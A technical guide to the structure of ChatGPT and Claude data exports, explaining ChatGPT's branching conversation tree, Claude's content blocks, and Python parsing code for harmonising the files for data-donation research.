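# Converting ChatGPT and Claude chat exports into one format, and tracking how the export files change

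## What chat exports are and why researchers need them in one format

A chat export is an archive of chat history and account data that the company behind a chatbot sends to a user on request. OpenAI offers one for ChatGPT and Anthropic offers one for Claude. Both companies send a ZIP file with the conversations in JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read. But the two companies name fields, arrange messages and write times differently, and no known document fully describes either file. Anyone who wants to compare how the two chatbots treat their users has to convert the files into one format first.

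### Requesting an export

According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, as it stood on 2 December 2026, ChatGPT users can request an export through the data controls in ChatGPT's settings or through the company's Privacy Portal, a separate site for requests about personal data. The settings option is available to Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts and to some workspaces on ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions. It is not available in Business, Enterprise and Healthcare workspaces, whose members must ask the workspace owner. OpenAI may take up to seven days to prepare the archive, then sends a link by email or text message. The link from a settings request expires 24 hours after the user receives it and works only from the account that made the request. In the forum post *How to Download All of Your ChatGPT Chats*, one user reported waiting three or four days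 for an archive dated 2 September 2026.

According to OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*, export is off by default for university accounts and an administrator has to switch it on. Workspaces with a data residency setting (which fixes the region where OpenAI keeps the data) can't use it. The Privacy Portal is more widely available, but BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT* reports that users must verify their identity, typically with a government document or multi-factor authentication.

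Claude's export rules differ in small ways that matter when writing instructions for volunteers. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* (version of 27 November 2026) says that users on the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans can export their data through the privacy settings on the website or in the desktop program, but not in the phone apps. Members of Team and Enterprise organisations can export their own chats once an owner allows it, and the Primary Owner can export the whole organisation's data. Anthropic warns of "a small delay" but gives no maximum wait. The emailed link expires 24 hours after Anthropic creates it and may work only once.

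These rules affect which chats a researcher can collect. A Claude user at a large company may be able to hand over work chats, while a ChatGPT user at the same company has no export button. Both companies' exports also leave out deleted material, so they may not show everything people asked. OpenAI warns that an export cannot restore deleted chats. According to Anthropic's *Export your organization's data* (April 2026), exports exclude messages, files and projects that users or retention settings removed before the request.

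### What is in the archive

Portable AI Memory, a project that maintains a shared format for chat histories and chatbot memories, has the most convenient side-by-side listing of the two archives. Its *OpenAI / ChatGPT* and *Anthropic / Claude* describe them as of February 2026.

| Contents | ChatGPT export | Claude export |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | `conversations.json` | `conversations.json` |
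| Account details | `user.json` | `users.json` |
| Projects | no separate file | `projects.json` |
| Memories about the user | no separate file | `memories.json` |
| Ratings of answers | `message_feedback.json` | no separate file |
| Publicly shared chats | `shared_conversations.json` | no separate file |
| Tool responses | `tool_messages.json` | no separate file |
| Readable copy for a browser | `chat.html` | no separate file |
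| Generated images | `.dat` files | no separate file |

The identical file name in the first row is a coincidence and doesn't mean the contents match. Even ChatGPT exports don't use the name consistently. OpenAI tells users in *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* that larger exports may contain numbered conversation files instead. The upload tool run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, expects the file in "current" exports to be at `personal/conversations/conversations.json`. By December 2026, OpenAI was also describing a new browser viewer, `index.html`, and noting that earlier exports may contain `chat.html`.

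The developer documentation *ChatGPT Export Format*, in a copy from April 2026, puts the size of an export at 1 to 10 megabytes for a light user and 1 to 10 gigabytes for the heaviest, much of it images and other files. ChatGPT's export can include files that people used in their conversations. Claude's leaves out the originals of uploaded files, though Anthropic says it includes any voice recordings the user shared with the company. If someone uploaded the same essay to both chatbots for criticism, the original file may be in only the ChatGPT export.

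### JSON, schemas and parsers

JSON, short for JavaScript Object Notation, writes data as pairs of a field name and a value. Curly brackets enclose a group of pairs and square brackets enclose a list. A value can itself be a group or a list, so the data can nest to any depth. Here is an invented message using three of the field names that Portable AI Memory found in Claude's file:

```
{"sender": "human",
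 "created_at": "2026-02-03T09:15:00Z",
 "text": "Is my plan sound?"}
```

A schema is the set of fields in a file, their types and how they nest. In this fragment the schema amounts to three fields, each holding text, all on one level. The same message in ChatGPT's schema, again following Portable AI Memory's account, goes deeper:

```
{"message": {"author": {"role": "user"},
  "create_time": 1770110100.0,
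  "content": {"content_type": "text", "parts": ["Is my plan sound?"]}}}
```

Both fragments are valid JSON, so any JSON library can open them. But the library has no built-in rule for treating "human" and "user" as the same party, or for reading 1770110100 (a count of seconds since the start of 1970) as 09:15 on 3 February 2026. Somebody has to write those rules into a parser, a program that reads an export and converts it into another form. That form may be a web page for one person to browse or a common format, meaning a single schema for exports from several providers. The LLM Conversations Viewer's *Supported Formats* page describes such a program, which converts ChatGPT and Claude exports into one internal structure before displaying them.

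Harmonisation is the more demanding task. It means converting differently built exports so that each field means the same thing for every provider, which a common format does not guarantee. For example, ChatGPT's file stores the output of a tool, such as a web search, as a separate message, while Claude's file stores it as a block inside a message. A parser could copy the messages from both files into a field called `messages` and count them. The count would then include search results for ChatGPT but not for Claude, and the error would not be visible in the resulting table.

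### Data donation and the rights behind it

Providers hold the logs of real conversations. Outside researchers can test a model with their own prompts, but those prompts are guesses at what people type. Researchers can get real conversations through data donation, a method in which people request their own data from a provider and consent to share it for research.

Researchers recruit participants and walk them through requesting an export. Participants wait for the archive and download it before the link expires. In many studies, a program on the participant's own computer then extracts the parts the researchers need, so the participant can review them and decide whether to send them. Epoch AI's upload tool does similar filtering in the browser, taking the conversation file from the ChatGPT archive and leaving images, audio and billing records on the user's computer. The conversations are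 still uploaded, and they can describe friends or patients who never consented.

People can donate their chat exports without any special law as long as the provider offers an export button, but the law makes the data harder to withhold. In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right of access, entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation is processing about them. Someone who asks electronically should normally get the copy in a commonly used electronic form. Article 20, the right to data portability, is narrower. It covers only data that the person provided to the organisation, and only where the organisation processes it by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. However, it has a stricter format requirement, because the data must come in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format", and it also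 lets the person pass the data on to another organisation.

JSON easily fits that phrase because software can pick out single items from it, which would be hard to do with a scanned printout. But Article 20 doesn't prescribe a file type or a schema for all providers. Recital 68, in the regulation's preamble, encourages organisations to develop interoperable formats but says that the right should not oblige them to run technically compatible systems. Two companies can therefore both meet the format requirement with files that a program needs separate instructions to read.

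It is harder to say whether a chatbot's replies count as data the user "provided". On a strict reading they do not, and an export without them would be of little use for studying the chatbot. Both exports include the replies, so researchers don't need to settle the question for now. Neither company names the GDPR on its export page, but *Exportação do ChatGPT não chegou?* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, connects OpenAI's Privacy Portal to the right of access under Brazil's data protection law.

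Neither provider lets users import its export files as chat history. Anthropic does not let users import an export into another personal Claude account. OpenAI lets users upload the conversation file to a new chat as reference material, but this does not recreate the old chats.

### A question that needs both files

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether ChatGPT agrees with its users more often than Claude does. (Excessive agreement is usually called sycophancy.) In principle, the researcher only has to find each message in which a user states an opinion, read the reply, and calculate the share of replies that agree. Some volunteers donate both their ChatGPT and Claude exports, and the researcher opens the two conversation files side by side.

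A search for messages from the role "user" finds everything the volunteers wrote to ChatGPT but nothing they wrote to Claude. That error is easy to spot, but identifying "the reply" to a message causes more trouble. In the Claude exports that Portable AI Memory observed in February 2026, messages are in a list. ChatGPT's messages form a graph, and when a user edits a message or asks for a new answer, the old and new continuations can both remain as branches.

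In a hypothetical chat, a user states ten opinions and ChatGPT agrees with six. The user thinks two of those six answers are flattery and regenerates them, and both new answers disagree. The file now holds twelve replies. The agreement rate is 60 per cent if the researcher counts only first answers, 50 per cent if they count all twelve, and 40 per cent if they count only the answers in the final version of the conversation. A Claude file with a single line of messages gives only one rate. The raw files don't show which of the three ChatGPT rates to compare with it, because that depends on what the researcher wants to measure.

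ChatGPT and Claude exports can both include a model's reasoning as well as its answers, but they label it differently. Portable AI Memory found reasoning in Claude's messages, in blocks called "thinking". In ChatGPT exports, it can appear under two content types, `thoughts` and `reasoning_recap`, which the forum script from September 2026 skips. A researcher who removes the reasoning from only one export will be comparing one chatbot's answers with the other's answers plus reasoning. Identifying the model behind each answer is another problem. Portable AI Memory lists a field for it in ChatGPT's messages but none in Claude's.

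### What the providers document

As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a field-by-field description of its conversation file. Such a description would make the conversion much easier.

OpenAI comes closer. Its help pages name the conversation file and mention assets and metadata. OpenAI's *Data Export* also lists the fields of one minor file, `shared_conversations`: an ID, a conversation ID, a title and an anonymity setting. The new viewer may go further. OpenAI promises that it will include "explanations of what the data means", but doesn't say on the help page whether these cover individual fields. OpenAI began describing the viewer only recently, since the July 2026 version of its *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* did not mention it.

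Anthropic's help pages list broad categories of data but don't name any files or fields. The categories also change. *Export your Claude data* did not mention voice recordings on 28 October 2026, but it did a month later. It is unclear whether the export changed in those weeks or only the wording.

Such documentation is possible. Google's *Chrome Schema Reference*, last updated in October 2024, gives the names, definitions and types of key fields in Chrome browser exports. It also includes the exact sentence that replaces data Google cannot export because of encryption.

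ChatGPT users have been asking for something similar for years. In the 2024 forum thread *Questions about the JSON structures in the exported conversations.json*, a poster asked whether documentation existed and got guesses from another user. A 2025 thread is titled *ChatGPT Export Data organization has changed ... again, with no documentation*. In *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html*, one user had ChatGPT write the parser, which took a few hours and little understanding of the code. *chatgpt-zod-schema* was an attempt at a community schema for ChatGPT exports. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists its creation and last recorded update about two hours apart on the same day in June 2025.

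The remaining sources are developers' own observations, which vary in quality. Portable AI Memory says it checked its ChatGPT description against "official OpenAI documentation" and community data, but it doesn't identify the documentation, and OpenAI's public help pages contain nothing as detailed as its field list. Its Claude description has a clearer basis, a real export with 90 conversations and 5,134 content parts. This is decent evidence of how one account's file looked in February 2026, but Portable AI Memory warns that either provider may change its format without notice.

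## How a ChatGPT export stores a conversation as a branching graph

In a ChatGPT export, each conversation is an object. The most important fields for reading it are `mapping`, which holds all the messages, and `current_node`, which marks the last message of the version that was active. When a user edits a question, `mapping` keeps both the original and the replacement, so a parser has to follow the links from message to message instead of reading `mapping` from top to bottom.

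The most detailed public description of these fields is *Data Models*, a companion page to *ChatGPT Export Format*, in a copy from before May 2026. It consists of type definitions that a converter checks files against. This makes it better evidence than most forum posts, because a serious mistake in a core field would probably have stopped the converter. But some of the definitions allow unknown fields, so they could be incomplete without causing an error. Portable AI Memory described the same nodes, parents and children in February 2026. In the middle of that month, according to a post in *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html*, OpenAI began storing conversations in several numbered files. Each file still holds a list of conversation objects.

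### Nodes and the links between them

The `mapping` field maps each identifier to a node. Each node has an `id`, a `parent` (the identifier of the node before it), a list of `children` (the identifiers of the nodes after it) and a `message`, which can be null.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how long it takes to write a novel (U1) and gets an answer (A1). The user then asks whether to quit their job and write one (U2), and ChatGPT replies (A2). The user doesn't like the reply, edits the question so that it is about their brother's job instead (U2b), and gets a new reply (A2b). The conversation object would look roughly like this, with short labels in place of the long identifiers and `{...}` in place of each message:

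```
{"title": "Writing a novel",
 "current_node": "A2b",
 "mapping": {
  "root": {"id": "root", "parent": null,   "children": ["U1"],        "message": null},
  "U1":   {"id": "U1",   "parent": "root", "children": ["A1"],        "message": {...}},
  "A1":   {"id": "A1",   "parent": "U1",   "children": ["U2", "U2b"], "message": {...}},
  "U2":   {"id": "U2",   "parent": "A1",   "children": ["A2"],        "message": {...}},
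  "A2":   {"id": "A2",   "parent": "U2",   "children": [],            "message": {...}},
  "U2b":  {"id": "U2b",  "parent": "A1",   "children": ["A2b"],       "message": {...}},
  "A2b":  {"id": "A2b",  "parent": "U2b",  "children": [],            "message": {...}}}}
```

The conversation forks at A1, whose two children are both user messages, so the fork must come from an edit. If the user had kept U2 and asked for a new answer, the fork would be at U2 and both children would be ChatGPT's messages. A researcher can therefore tell edits from regenerated answers by checking who wrote the sibling messages, although *Data Models* mentions only edits as a cause of branches.

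According to *Data Models*, every conversation has exactly one root node, whose parent and message are both null. In the sample conversation on the LLM Conversations Viewer page, however, the first node has a null parent but contains the user's "Hello!". That sample has identifiers such as `node-id-1` and looks like a simplified illustration, so it is weak evidence about real files. A parser should still handle both cases, because one that always discards the first node would lose "Hello!". It can do this easily by finding the node with a null parent and checking whether that node contains a message.

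### Why the graph is a tree

*Data Models* and Portable AI Memory both call this structure a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between them. It is directed if the links have a direction, and acyclic if no route along them returns to its starting point. The label is correct but broader than necessary, because a node in a DAG can have several parents, while the `parent` field of a ChatGPT node holds only one identifier or null.

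That restriction makes the graph a tree. Following `parent` from any node gives only one possible next node at each step and never reaches the same node twice. Because the number of nodes is finite, the path must end at a node without a parent. If the conversation has only one such node, every path ends there, and exactly one path connects this root to each message. This structure is called a rooted tree. It always has one fewer link than it has nodes, and the example has seven nodes and six parent links.

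Because branches in a tree never merge, a parser walking backwards from the last message never has to choose between two histories. A conversation without edits or regenerated answers is also a tree, just one without forks.

### Recovering the active path

The active path is the single line of messages from the root to `current_node`. Since each node has only one parent, it is easier to find from the end:

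```
def active_path(conversation):
    nodes = conversation["mapping"]
    node_id = conversation.get("current_node")
    if node_id is None:
        raise ValueError("no current_node")
    path, seen = [], set()
    while node_id is not None:
        if node_id in seen or node_id not in nodes:
            raise ValueError("broken link at " + node_id)
        seen.add(node_id)
        path.append(nodes[node_id])
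        node_id = nodes[node_id].get("parent")
    path.reverse()
    messages = [n["message"] for n in path if n.get("message")]
    return [m for m in messages if m.get("weight") != 0]
```

In the example, the walk visits A2b, U2b, A1, U1 and the root. Reversing the list puts the root first, and the last two lines remove it because it has no message. This leaves U1, A1, U2b and A2b, four of the six messages. The result omits the question about the user's own job and ChatGPT's reply (U2 and A2), the exchange a researcher studying flattery might want most.

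The last line removes hidden messages. In *Data Models*, a visible message has a `weight` of 1.0 and a hidden or system message has a `weight` of 0.0. Create Context Graph's *Chat Import Schema*, the documentation for another importer, uses the `is_visually_hidden_from_conversation` flag instead. It isn't clear whether the two always agree, so it is safer to check both. The code above also keeps messages with blank text, which may be worth dropping.

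A parser has to walk the graph before it filters out hidden nodes. A hidden node still holds the link to its parent, so deleting hidden nodes first can cut the conversation in two.

A script that a user posted in the *Decoding Exported Data* thread by about September 2024 follows the same steps, but it keeps only messages whose content type is `text`, and only the first part of each. This was good enough for people who wanted a readable copy of their chats, and several thanked the author. But the output leaves large gaps in the record of a conversation, as the list of content types below shows.

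### Recovering every branch

To get the abandoned versions too, a parser starts at the root and works down through the children, copying the path so far whenever it meets a fork. The version below works out the children from the `parent` fields and ignores the `children` lists:

```
def all_branches(mapping):
    children = {}
    for node_id, node in mapping.items():
        children.setdefault(node.get("parent"), []).append(node_id)
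    stack = [[root] for root in children.get(None, [])]
    while stack:
        path = stack.pop()
        below = children.get(path[-1], [])
        if not below:
            yield path
        for child in below:
            stack.append(path + [child])
```

A recursive function would be shorter, but Python allows only about 1,000 nested calls by default, and a long conversation can have more nodes than that.

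For the example, the function produces two paths. Both begin with the root, followed by U1 and A1, and then one continues to U2 and A2 while the other continues to U2b and A2b. The paths contain eight messages, although the user and ChatGPT wrote only six, because U1 and A1 appear in both. If you save each path as a separate conversation and then count messages, you will count the early part of a much-edited chat many times. It is safer to count messages by going through `mapping` once. The paths are useful for seeing which messages came before a reply.

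Create Context Graph's importer doesn't use `current_node`. It starts at the root and follows the last child at every fork. If ChatGPT adds new children at the end of the list, this gives the right branch in the example, because U2b comes after U2. But if the user then goes back to the first version and asks a third question (U3) below A2, and ChatGPT answers (A3), `current_node` should point to A3. U2b is still the last child of A1, so the importer returns the conversation about the brother and misses U3 and A3.

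### Roles and content types

Each message has an author with one of four roles. The user's messages have the role `user` and the model's have `assistant`. The role `tool` marks the output of a tool, and `system` marks context that ChatGPT's software adds. Each message also has a content type, which determines what is in the message and where a parser has to look for it. *Data Models* lists twelve:

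| Content type | Role | What the message holds |
|---|---|---|
| `text` | any | plain text |
| `multimodal_text` | user, assistant | text mixed with pointers to images or files |
| `code` | tool | source code for a tool to run |
| `execution_output` | tool | output of the code |
| `computer_output` | tool | a screenshot and browser state |
| `thoughts` | assistant | the model's reasoning |
| `reasoning_recap` | assistant | a label such as "Thought for 12s" |
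| `sonic_webpage` | tool | a web search result |
| `tether_quote` | tool | text extracted from a file |
| `tether_browsing_display` | tool | a loading placeholder |
| `user_editable_context` | user | the user's custom instructions |
| `system_error` | tool | an error from a tool |

A message's role doesn't reliably show who typed it. Custom instructions are preferences that a user writes in the settings, such as "keep answers short". According to *Data Models*, they have the role `user`, so a parser that counts every `user` message as a question would include them. The 2024 forum script instead looks for them in `system` messages flagged `is_user_system_message`. It is unclear whether OpenAI moved them or whether both forms exist.

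The text isn't always in the same field either. For `text` and `multimodal_text` it is in a list called `parts`, while for `code`, `execution_output`, `sonic_webpage`, `tether_quote` and `system_error` it is in a field called `text`. A parser that reads only `parts` will therefore get the conversation but none of the code or search results. Reasoning of type `thoughts` is in a list called `thoughts`, where each item has a `content`, a shorter `summary` and a marker for whether it is finished. *Data Models* names the other four types without describing their fields, so anyone writing a parser has to look in a real export to find their content.

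The opposite mistake is to treat everything in the export as ChatGPT's words. A `sonic_webpage` message contains the full text of a web page, which can be many times longer than the answer that cites it. Anyone comparing the length of ChatGPT's and Claude's replies should leave these messages out, because they may make ChatGPT's replies seem much longer than they are.

The list has probably grown over time. A July 2024 copy of *ChatGPTからエクスポートしたconversations.json*, a Japanese user's notes on an export, includes seven of the twelve types. It lacks `sonic_webpage`, `computer_output`, `user_editable_context` and the two reasoning types, `thoughts` and `reasoning_recap`. The author marked the notes as unfinished and may just not have come across the missing types. Both reasoning types were in exports by 19 May 2025. On that date, according to Martian Software's *All ChatKeeper Releases*, ChatKeeper,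 a program that turns ChatGPT exports into text files, began to write out reasoning. Its developer explained in the forum thread that this also stopped warnings about the two types.

The table has no entry for Canvas, ChatGPT's side panel for working on a document, although ChatKeeper has supported it since December 2024. The developer wrote in the forum that Canvas and search needed a lot of processing that even the viewer in OpenAI's export didn't do. If that is right, a parser's output can match `chat.html` and still be missing content.

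### Pointers to images and files

The conversation file doesn't contain images. It contains pointers to them. *Data Models* gives an example of a `multimodal_text` message in which the first item in `parts` is an image pointer and the second is the user's request, "Give the prompt to generate this image." Shortened, it looks like this:

```
{"content_type": "multimodal_text",
 "parts": [
  {"content_type": "image_asset_pointer",
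   "asset_pointer": "file-service://file-8Vk2ls8JSO2iOVBq87yJ880Q",
   "size_bytes": 129054},
  "Give the prompt to generate this image."]}
```

The 2024 forum script drops this message because its type isn't `text`, but it keeps ChatGPT's answer if that is plain text. The transcript then has an answer with no question before it. Adding `multimodal_text` to the accepted types wouldn't fix this, because the script would keep only the first part, the pointer, and still lose the request.

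To find the image, a parser removes `file-service://` from the pointer and looks for a file whose name starts with the remaining identifier. *ChatGPT Export Format* uses the same identifier in its sample of `export_manifest.json`, a list of all the files in the archive. The matching file is `file-8Vk2ls8JSO2iOVBq87yJ880Q-example.jpeg`. Its size, 129,054 bytes, is the same as the size in the pointer, so a parser can compare the two to check that it has the right file. Messages can also have a list of attachments in their metadata, which gives each file's identifier, original name and size.

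Some pointers instead begin with `sediment://`, followed by an identifier made up of `file_` and a hexadecimal string. Both forms can occur in one archive. The converter looks for the files first in the main folder, then in each conversation's image folder, the folder for images from OpenAI's DALL-E image generator and the user's workspace folders, before trying the older file names. If it finds nothing, it logs a warning and leaves a "missing asset" comment in the text. OpenAI has changed these conventions before. *ChatGPT Export Data organization has changed ... again, with no documentation*, a user's complaint from 2025, reports that the new conversations could be imported but calls the images "a puzzle".

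### One answer can take several nodes

On screen, a ChatGPT conversation alternates between a question and an answer. In the file, one answer may be a whole chain of nodes. Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks how many rows have no date. ChatGPT reasons about the request, writes a few lines of code, runs them and reports the result. Going by the types in *Data Models*, the question could be followed by these messages:

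1. the reasoning (`assistant`, `thoughts`)
2. the label that shows how long it took (`assistant`, `reasoning_recap`)
3. the code (`tool`, `code`)
4. the output of the code (`tool`, `execution_output`)
5. the answer (`assistant`, `text`)

The user sees one answer. A parser that counts messages with the role `assistant` finds three, and one that counts everything after the question finds five. The higher counts don't indicate an error in the file, but the correct number of answers is one.

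Greasy Fork's browser script *ChatGPT Message Info* deals with the same problem on ChatGPT's website by merging chains of system, tool and assistant nodes into single nodes before it displays information about them. It also merges the opening system nodes with the root, which is named `client-created-root` in the website's data. The script reads that data rather than the export, so the export may not have the same chains. But the script shows that ChatGPT's own records split one answer into pieces, which fits the content types in the export.

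A parser can undo the split by grouping messages into turns, each containing one question from the user and everything that follows until the next question. The parser follows the active path and starts a new turn at each visible `user` message of type `text` or `multimodal_text`. Custom instructions have a different type, so they don't start a turn. Within a turn, the answer is the text from `assistant`, excluding any reasoning. The message's `channel` field can help identify the reasoning. According to *Data Models*, `commentary` marks reasoning and `final` marks the finished response in a turn with several steps. The field is null for ordinary messages, so a parser that keeps only `final` would discard most simple answers.

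The novel-writing conversation has seven nodes and six messages, three of them from the user, but only two turns on its active path. Papers that report "the number of messages" in a set of ChatGPT exports should state which of these they counted.

### Where the algorithm fails

Export files can be damaged. In January 2025, Martian Software released a version of ChatKeeper with better handling of "corrupted exports and unexpected conversation data". Failures are most dangerous when they produce a plausible transcript.

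If `current_node` is missing, the 2024 forum script never enters its loop and saves an empty text file without an error message. LLM Conversations Viewer recognises a ChatGPT file by its `mapping` and `current_node` fields, so it probably rejects a file without `current_node`. A parser could instead select a path by taking the last child at each fork, or the branch with the most recent message. Either method may select the wrong path, so the output should mark the path as a guess.

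A broken parent link cuts off the beginning of a conversation. If U1 were missing from the example, the forum script would walk back from A2b to A1, fail to find U1, and stop, leaving a conversation that opens with an answer. A longer script in the same thread looks up each node directly and would crash at that point, which is preferable for research. When collecting all branches, a script can detect the same problem by comparing the nodes in the paths with the nodes in `mapping`, because the function above never reaches a node whose parent is missing.

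The links from parents to children can be missing too. Around the start of October 2026, Superkikim announced a fix in *Nexus AI Chat Importer*, a plug-in that brings chats into the note-taking program Obsidian, for ChatGPT exports that "only link messages to their parent". The plug-in had stopped pairing image prompts with their images in those files. The active path can still be traced, since that doesn't use `children`. A parser that walks down the `children` lists would stop at the root and find nothing, which is why the lists are rebuilt from the parent links.

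The root node's message is null, so code that reads the author of every message will crash when it reaches the root. The code should skip the null message and keep following the links.

The last mistake is to sort messages by time. This usually gives the right order for a conversation without branches, but it mixes separate branches together. In the example it gives U1, A1, U2, A2, U2b, A2b, which reads as if the user asked about their own job, heard ChatGPT's view, and then asked about their brother's. But A2b belongs to a branch in which the user never asked about their own job. The summary of Neo4j's *Don’t Flatten the Tree* (2026), a talk about loading chat histories into a graph database, warns that once the branches are in one line, software links claims from alternative answers as if they belonged to a single conversation. Sorting can also fail because, according to *Data Models*,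 a message's time can be null.

A PowerShell version of the forum script sorts the list in descending order instead of reversing it, though its author says it "does the same thing" as the original. Sorting can't reliably restore the order of the conversation, because the entries contain only an author and a text.

### After the changes of May and June 2026

Except for Superkikim's report, the sources used above for fields and content types predate the summer of 2026, and OpenAI has changed the export since. On 4 June, Martian Software's *ChatKeeper 2026.06.001-adventure (Adventure Build)* (2026) reported changes to "the internal structure of the export json". ChatKeeper was warning about message types it couldn't handle, and it failed on a field that was now null, which the developer didn't name.

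Martian Software's *ChatKeeper 2026.06.003-adventure (Adventure Build)* (2026) distinguishes two changes. The first, in late May, restructured ChatGPT's internal messages, and by 22 June the program could read the new files. The second, in June, removed information, including reasoning, generated images and the replies to image requests. The developer thought this was a bug and reported it to OpenAI. In October, the company was still warning users that some exports lacked generated images and "even entire conversation turns".

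These notes don't show whether `mapping` or `current_node` changed, but the tree probably remains. ChatKeeper's developer had most features working again within about three weeks, and would likely have mentioned a replacement for the whole graph. The fix to Nexus also suggests that the tree remains, since it concerns exports that contain parent links. But Superkikim doesn't date those exports, and no one seems to have published a description of the fields in a file from after June. In a new export, the parent links are therefore likely to be present, `current_node` needs checking, and the `children` lists may be missing. The two functions above use only the parent links and `current_node`.

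The content types are less certain. A file without `thoughts` might come from a user who never used a reasoning model, or from an export that left the reasoning out. Missing images are harder to notice than they were before June. The converter adds its "missing asset" comment when it finds a pointer to an absent file, so if the export drops the whole reply, including the pointer, no comment appears. It also isn't known what happens to the links around a missing reply. If the next question's parent is still the lost node, the walk breaks and the parser can report it. If its parent is the node before the gap, the walk succeeds, and the transcript shows a user asking two questions in a row.

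## How a Claude export stores a conversation as a list of messages

In a Claude export, each conversation is an object containing a list of messages called `chat_messages`. A parser can read this list from top to bottom, whereas a ChatGPT export requires it to walk a graph. But a single message can hold Claude's reasoning, several web searches and the answer, which complicates parsing. It is unclear what happens to a question the user edited, or to an answer the user asked Claude to redo.

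Two descriptions of the file seem to be based on real exports. One is the February 2026 field list from Portable AI Memory. The other is a June 2026 copy of *claude_ai_export.rs*, the code that pond, a program for collecting chat logs, uses to read Claude exports. Comments in the code give figures for 1,488 conversations, although its tests use invented data.

### The conversation object

With the field names from Portable AI Memory, the conversation about writing a novel would look roughly like this in a Claude export:

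```
[{"uuid": "c-1",
  "name": "Writing a novel",
  "summary": "",
  "account": {"uuid": "a-1"},
  "created_at": "2026-02-03T09:15:00Z",
  "updated_at": "2026-02-03T09:21:40Z",
  "chat_messages": [{...}, {...}, {...}, {...}]}]
```

The `uuid` identifies the conversation and `name` is its title. `summary` can hold a short description, and LLM Conversations Viewer treats this field as optional. The `account` object contains the user's account identifier, and pond's author found one on every conversation. The same identifier is probably also in `users.json`, beside the user's full name, email address and phone number, so researchers should replace the identifier before pooling files from several people.

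The outer square brackets show that the file is one list of conversations. According to a comment in pond's code, Anthropic sorts that list by `updated_at`, so a chat's position changes when the user returns to it and doesn't show when the chat began.

Sources differ on the file's structure. Create Context Graph expects a file called `conversations.jsonl` with one object per line, which an ordinary JSON library would reject at the second line. In April 2026, mvalentsev (2026) proposed a fix to another importer, which had been saving files that call the message list `messages` as a single block of plain text. mvalentsev said the author field also varies, but took the `messages` variant from an earlier bug fix, so the evidence for it is second-hand. There is better evidence for the version with a JSON list and `chat_messages`.

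### What a message contains

Portable AI Memory lists eight fields for a message, including a `uuid`, a `sender` (either `human` or `assistant`), and the timestamps `created_at` and `updated_at`. The `attachments` and `files` fields are lists that describe what the user uploaded. The `text` and `content` fields contain the words of the message.

`text` is a single string. `content` is a list of content blocks, each with a `type` that determines its other fields. Portable AI Memory found five types in its export:

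| Block type | What it holds | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| `text` | words shown to the reader | `text`, `citations` |
| `thinking` | Claude's reasoning | `thinking`, `summaries`, `cut_off` |
| `tool_use` | a request to a tool, such as a web search | `name`, `input`, `id` |
| `tool_result` | what the tool returned | `name`, `content`, `is_error`, `tool_use_id` |
| `token_budget` | internal bookkeeping | nothing useful |

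Any block may also have a `start_timestamp` and a `stop_timestamp`, so a researcher could in principle measure how long Claude spent on a search. When a block had a `flags` field, it was always null.

The reasoning is in a field called `thinking`, so a parser that collects only the `text` field of every block will skip it without warning. A researcher may want to leave the reasoning out, but should do so deliberately. LibreChat's *Import and Export Conversations*, in a copy from October 2026, describes an importer that brings in the thinking blocks along with the text.

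The `token_budget` type is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with the conversation. Create Context Graph lists only the other four types, and pond has rules for the same four. To avoid losing data, pond copies the whole of any block with an unknown type into the conversation as text. A `token_budget` block would therefore appear as JSON in the middle of a chat, and a word count would include it.

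### Choosing between `text` and `content`

Suppose the user asks how long it takes to write a novel and Claude searches the web before answering. This invented message uses the reported field names, without the dates and uploads:

```
{"uuid": "m-2",
 "sender": "assistant",
 "text": "Often two years or more.",
 "content": [
  {"type": "thinking",
   "thinking": "They may be planning around this. Check."},
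  {"type": "tool_use", "id": null, "name": "web_search",
   "input": {"query": "how long novelists take"}},
  {"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": null, "name": "web_search",
   "is_error": false,
   "content": [{"type": "knowledge", "title": "Novelists on their first drafts"}]},
  {"type": "text", "text": "Often two years or more.", "citations": []}]}
```

The `text` field contains only the answer. The `content` field also shows that Claude reasoned first, what it searched for and which page it found. A researcher studying whether Claude checks its claims would find no sign of checking in `text`.

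The example assumes that `text` contains the same words as the last block. Anthropic doesn't document how it fills `text`, and a real message may have several text blocks with searches between them. A converter should therefore read `content` whenever that list isn't empty.

It still needs `text` as a fallback. Portable AI Memory's conversion rule uses `content` only "if non-empty", which suggests that the list can be empty. The sample conversation from LLM Conversations Viewer, with dates in January 2024, has no `content` field at all, while Basic Memory's *test_import_claude_conversations.py* uses a sample with dates in January 2025 that has both fields. Both are made-up samples, so they can't date the introduction of `content`, but a parser may well meet both kinds of file. This function covers them:

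```
def visible_text(message):
    blocks = message.get("content") or []
    if not blocks:
        return message.get("text") or ""
    return "\n".join(b.get("text") or ""
                     for b in blocks if b.get("type") == "text")
```

pond reads only `content` when it builds the parts of a message. If the list were empty and `text` were full, it would produce a message with no parts. The opposite error is to keep both fields and count the words in each, which doubles the length of every reply. It is also worth flagging any message for which the function returns nothing although `text` has something in it, since that would mean that the words are in a block type the parser doesn't know.

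pond relabels messages as tool messages if their `sender` is `human` but they contain only `tool_result` blocks. The only example is in the invented test data, so it is unclear how often real exports contain such messages. If they do, a parser that counts `human` messages would count search results as questions from the user.

pond also treats a message with any unexpected sender, or none, as the user's. If a file used `role` instead of `sender`, every reply from Claude would appear under the user's name. The conversation would still read quite naturally, apart from the user answering all their own questions.

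### Linking a tool's result to the call

A `tool_use` block records Claude's request to a tool, and a `tool_result` block records the tool's response. Claude's consumer export apparently has no shared identifier linking each result to its call.

The two main sources describe the gap differently. In Portable AI Memory's examples, the call's `id` and the result's `tool_use_id` are both null. pond's author writes that the result has no `tool_use_id`. Both could be describing the same thing, because programmers often treat a null field and an absent one alike. Anthropic could also have dropped the field between February and June. Portable AI Memory doesn't say whether the identifiers were null throughout its export or only in the example blocks.

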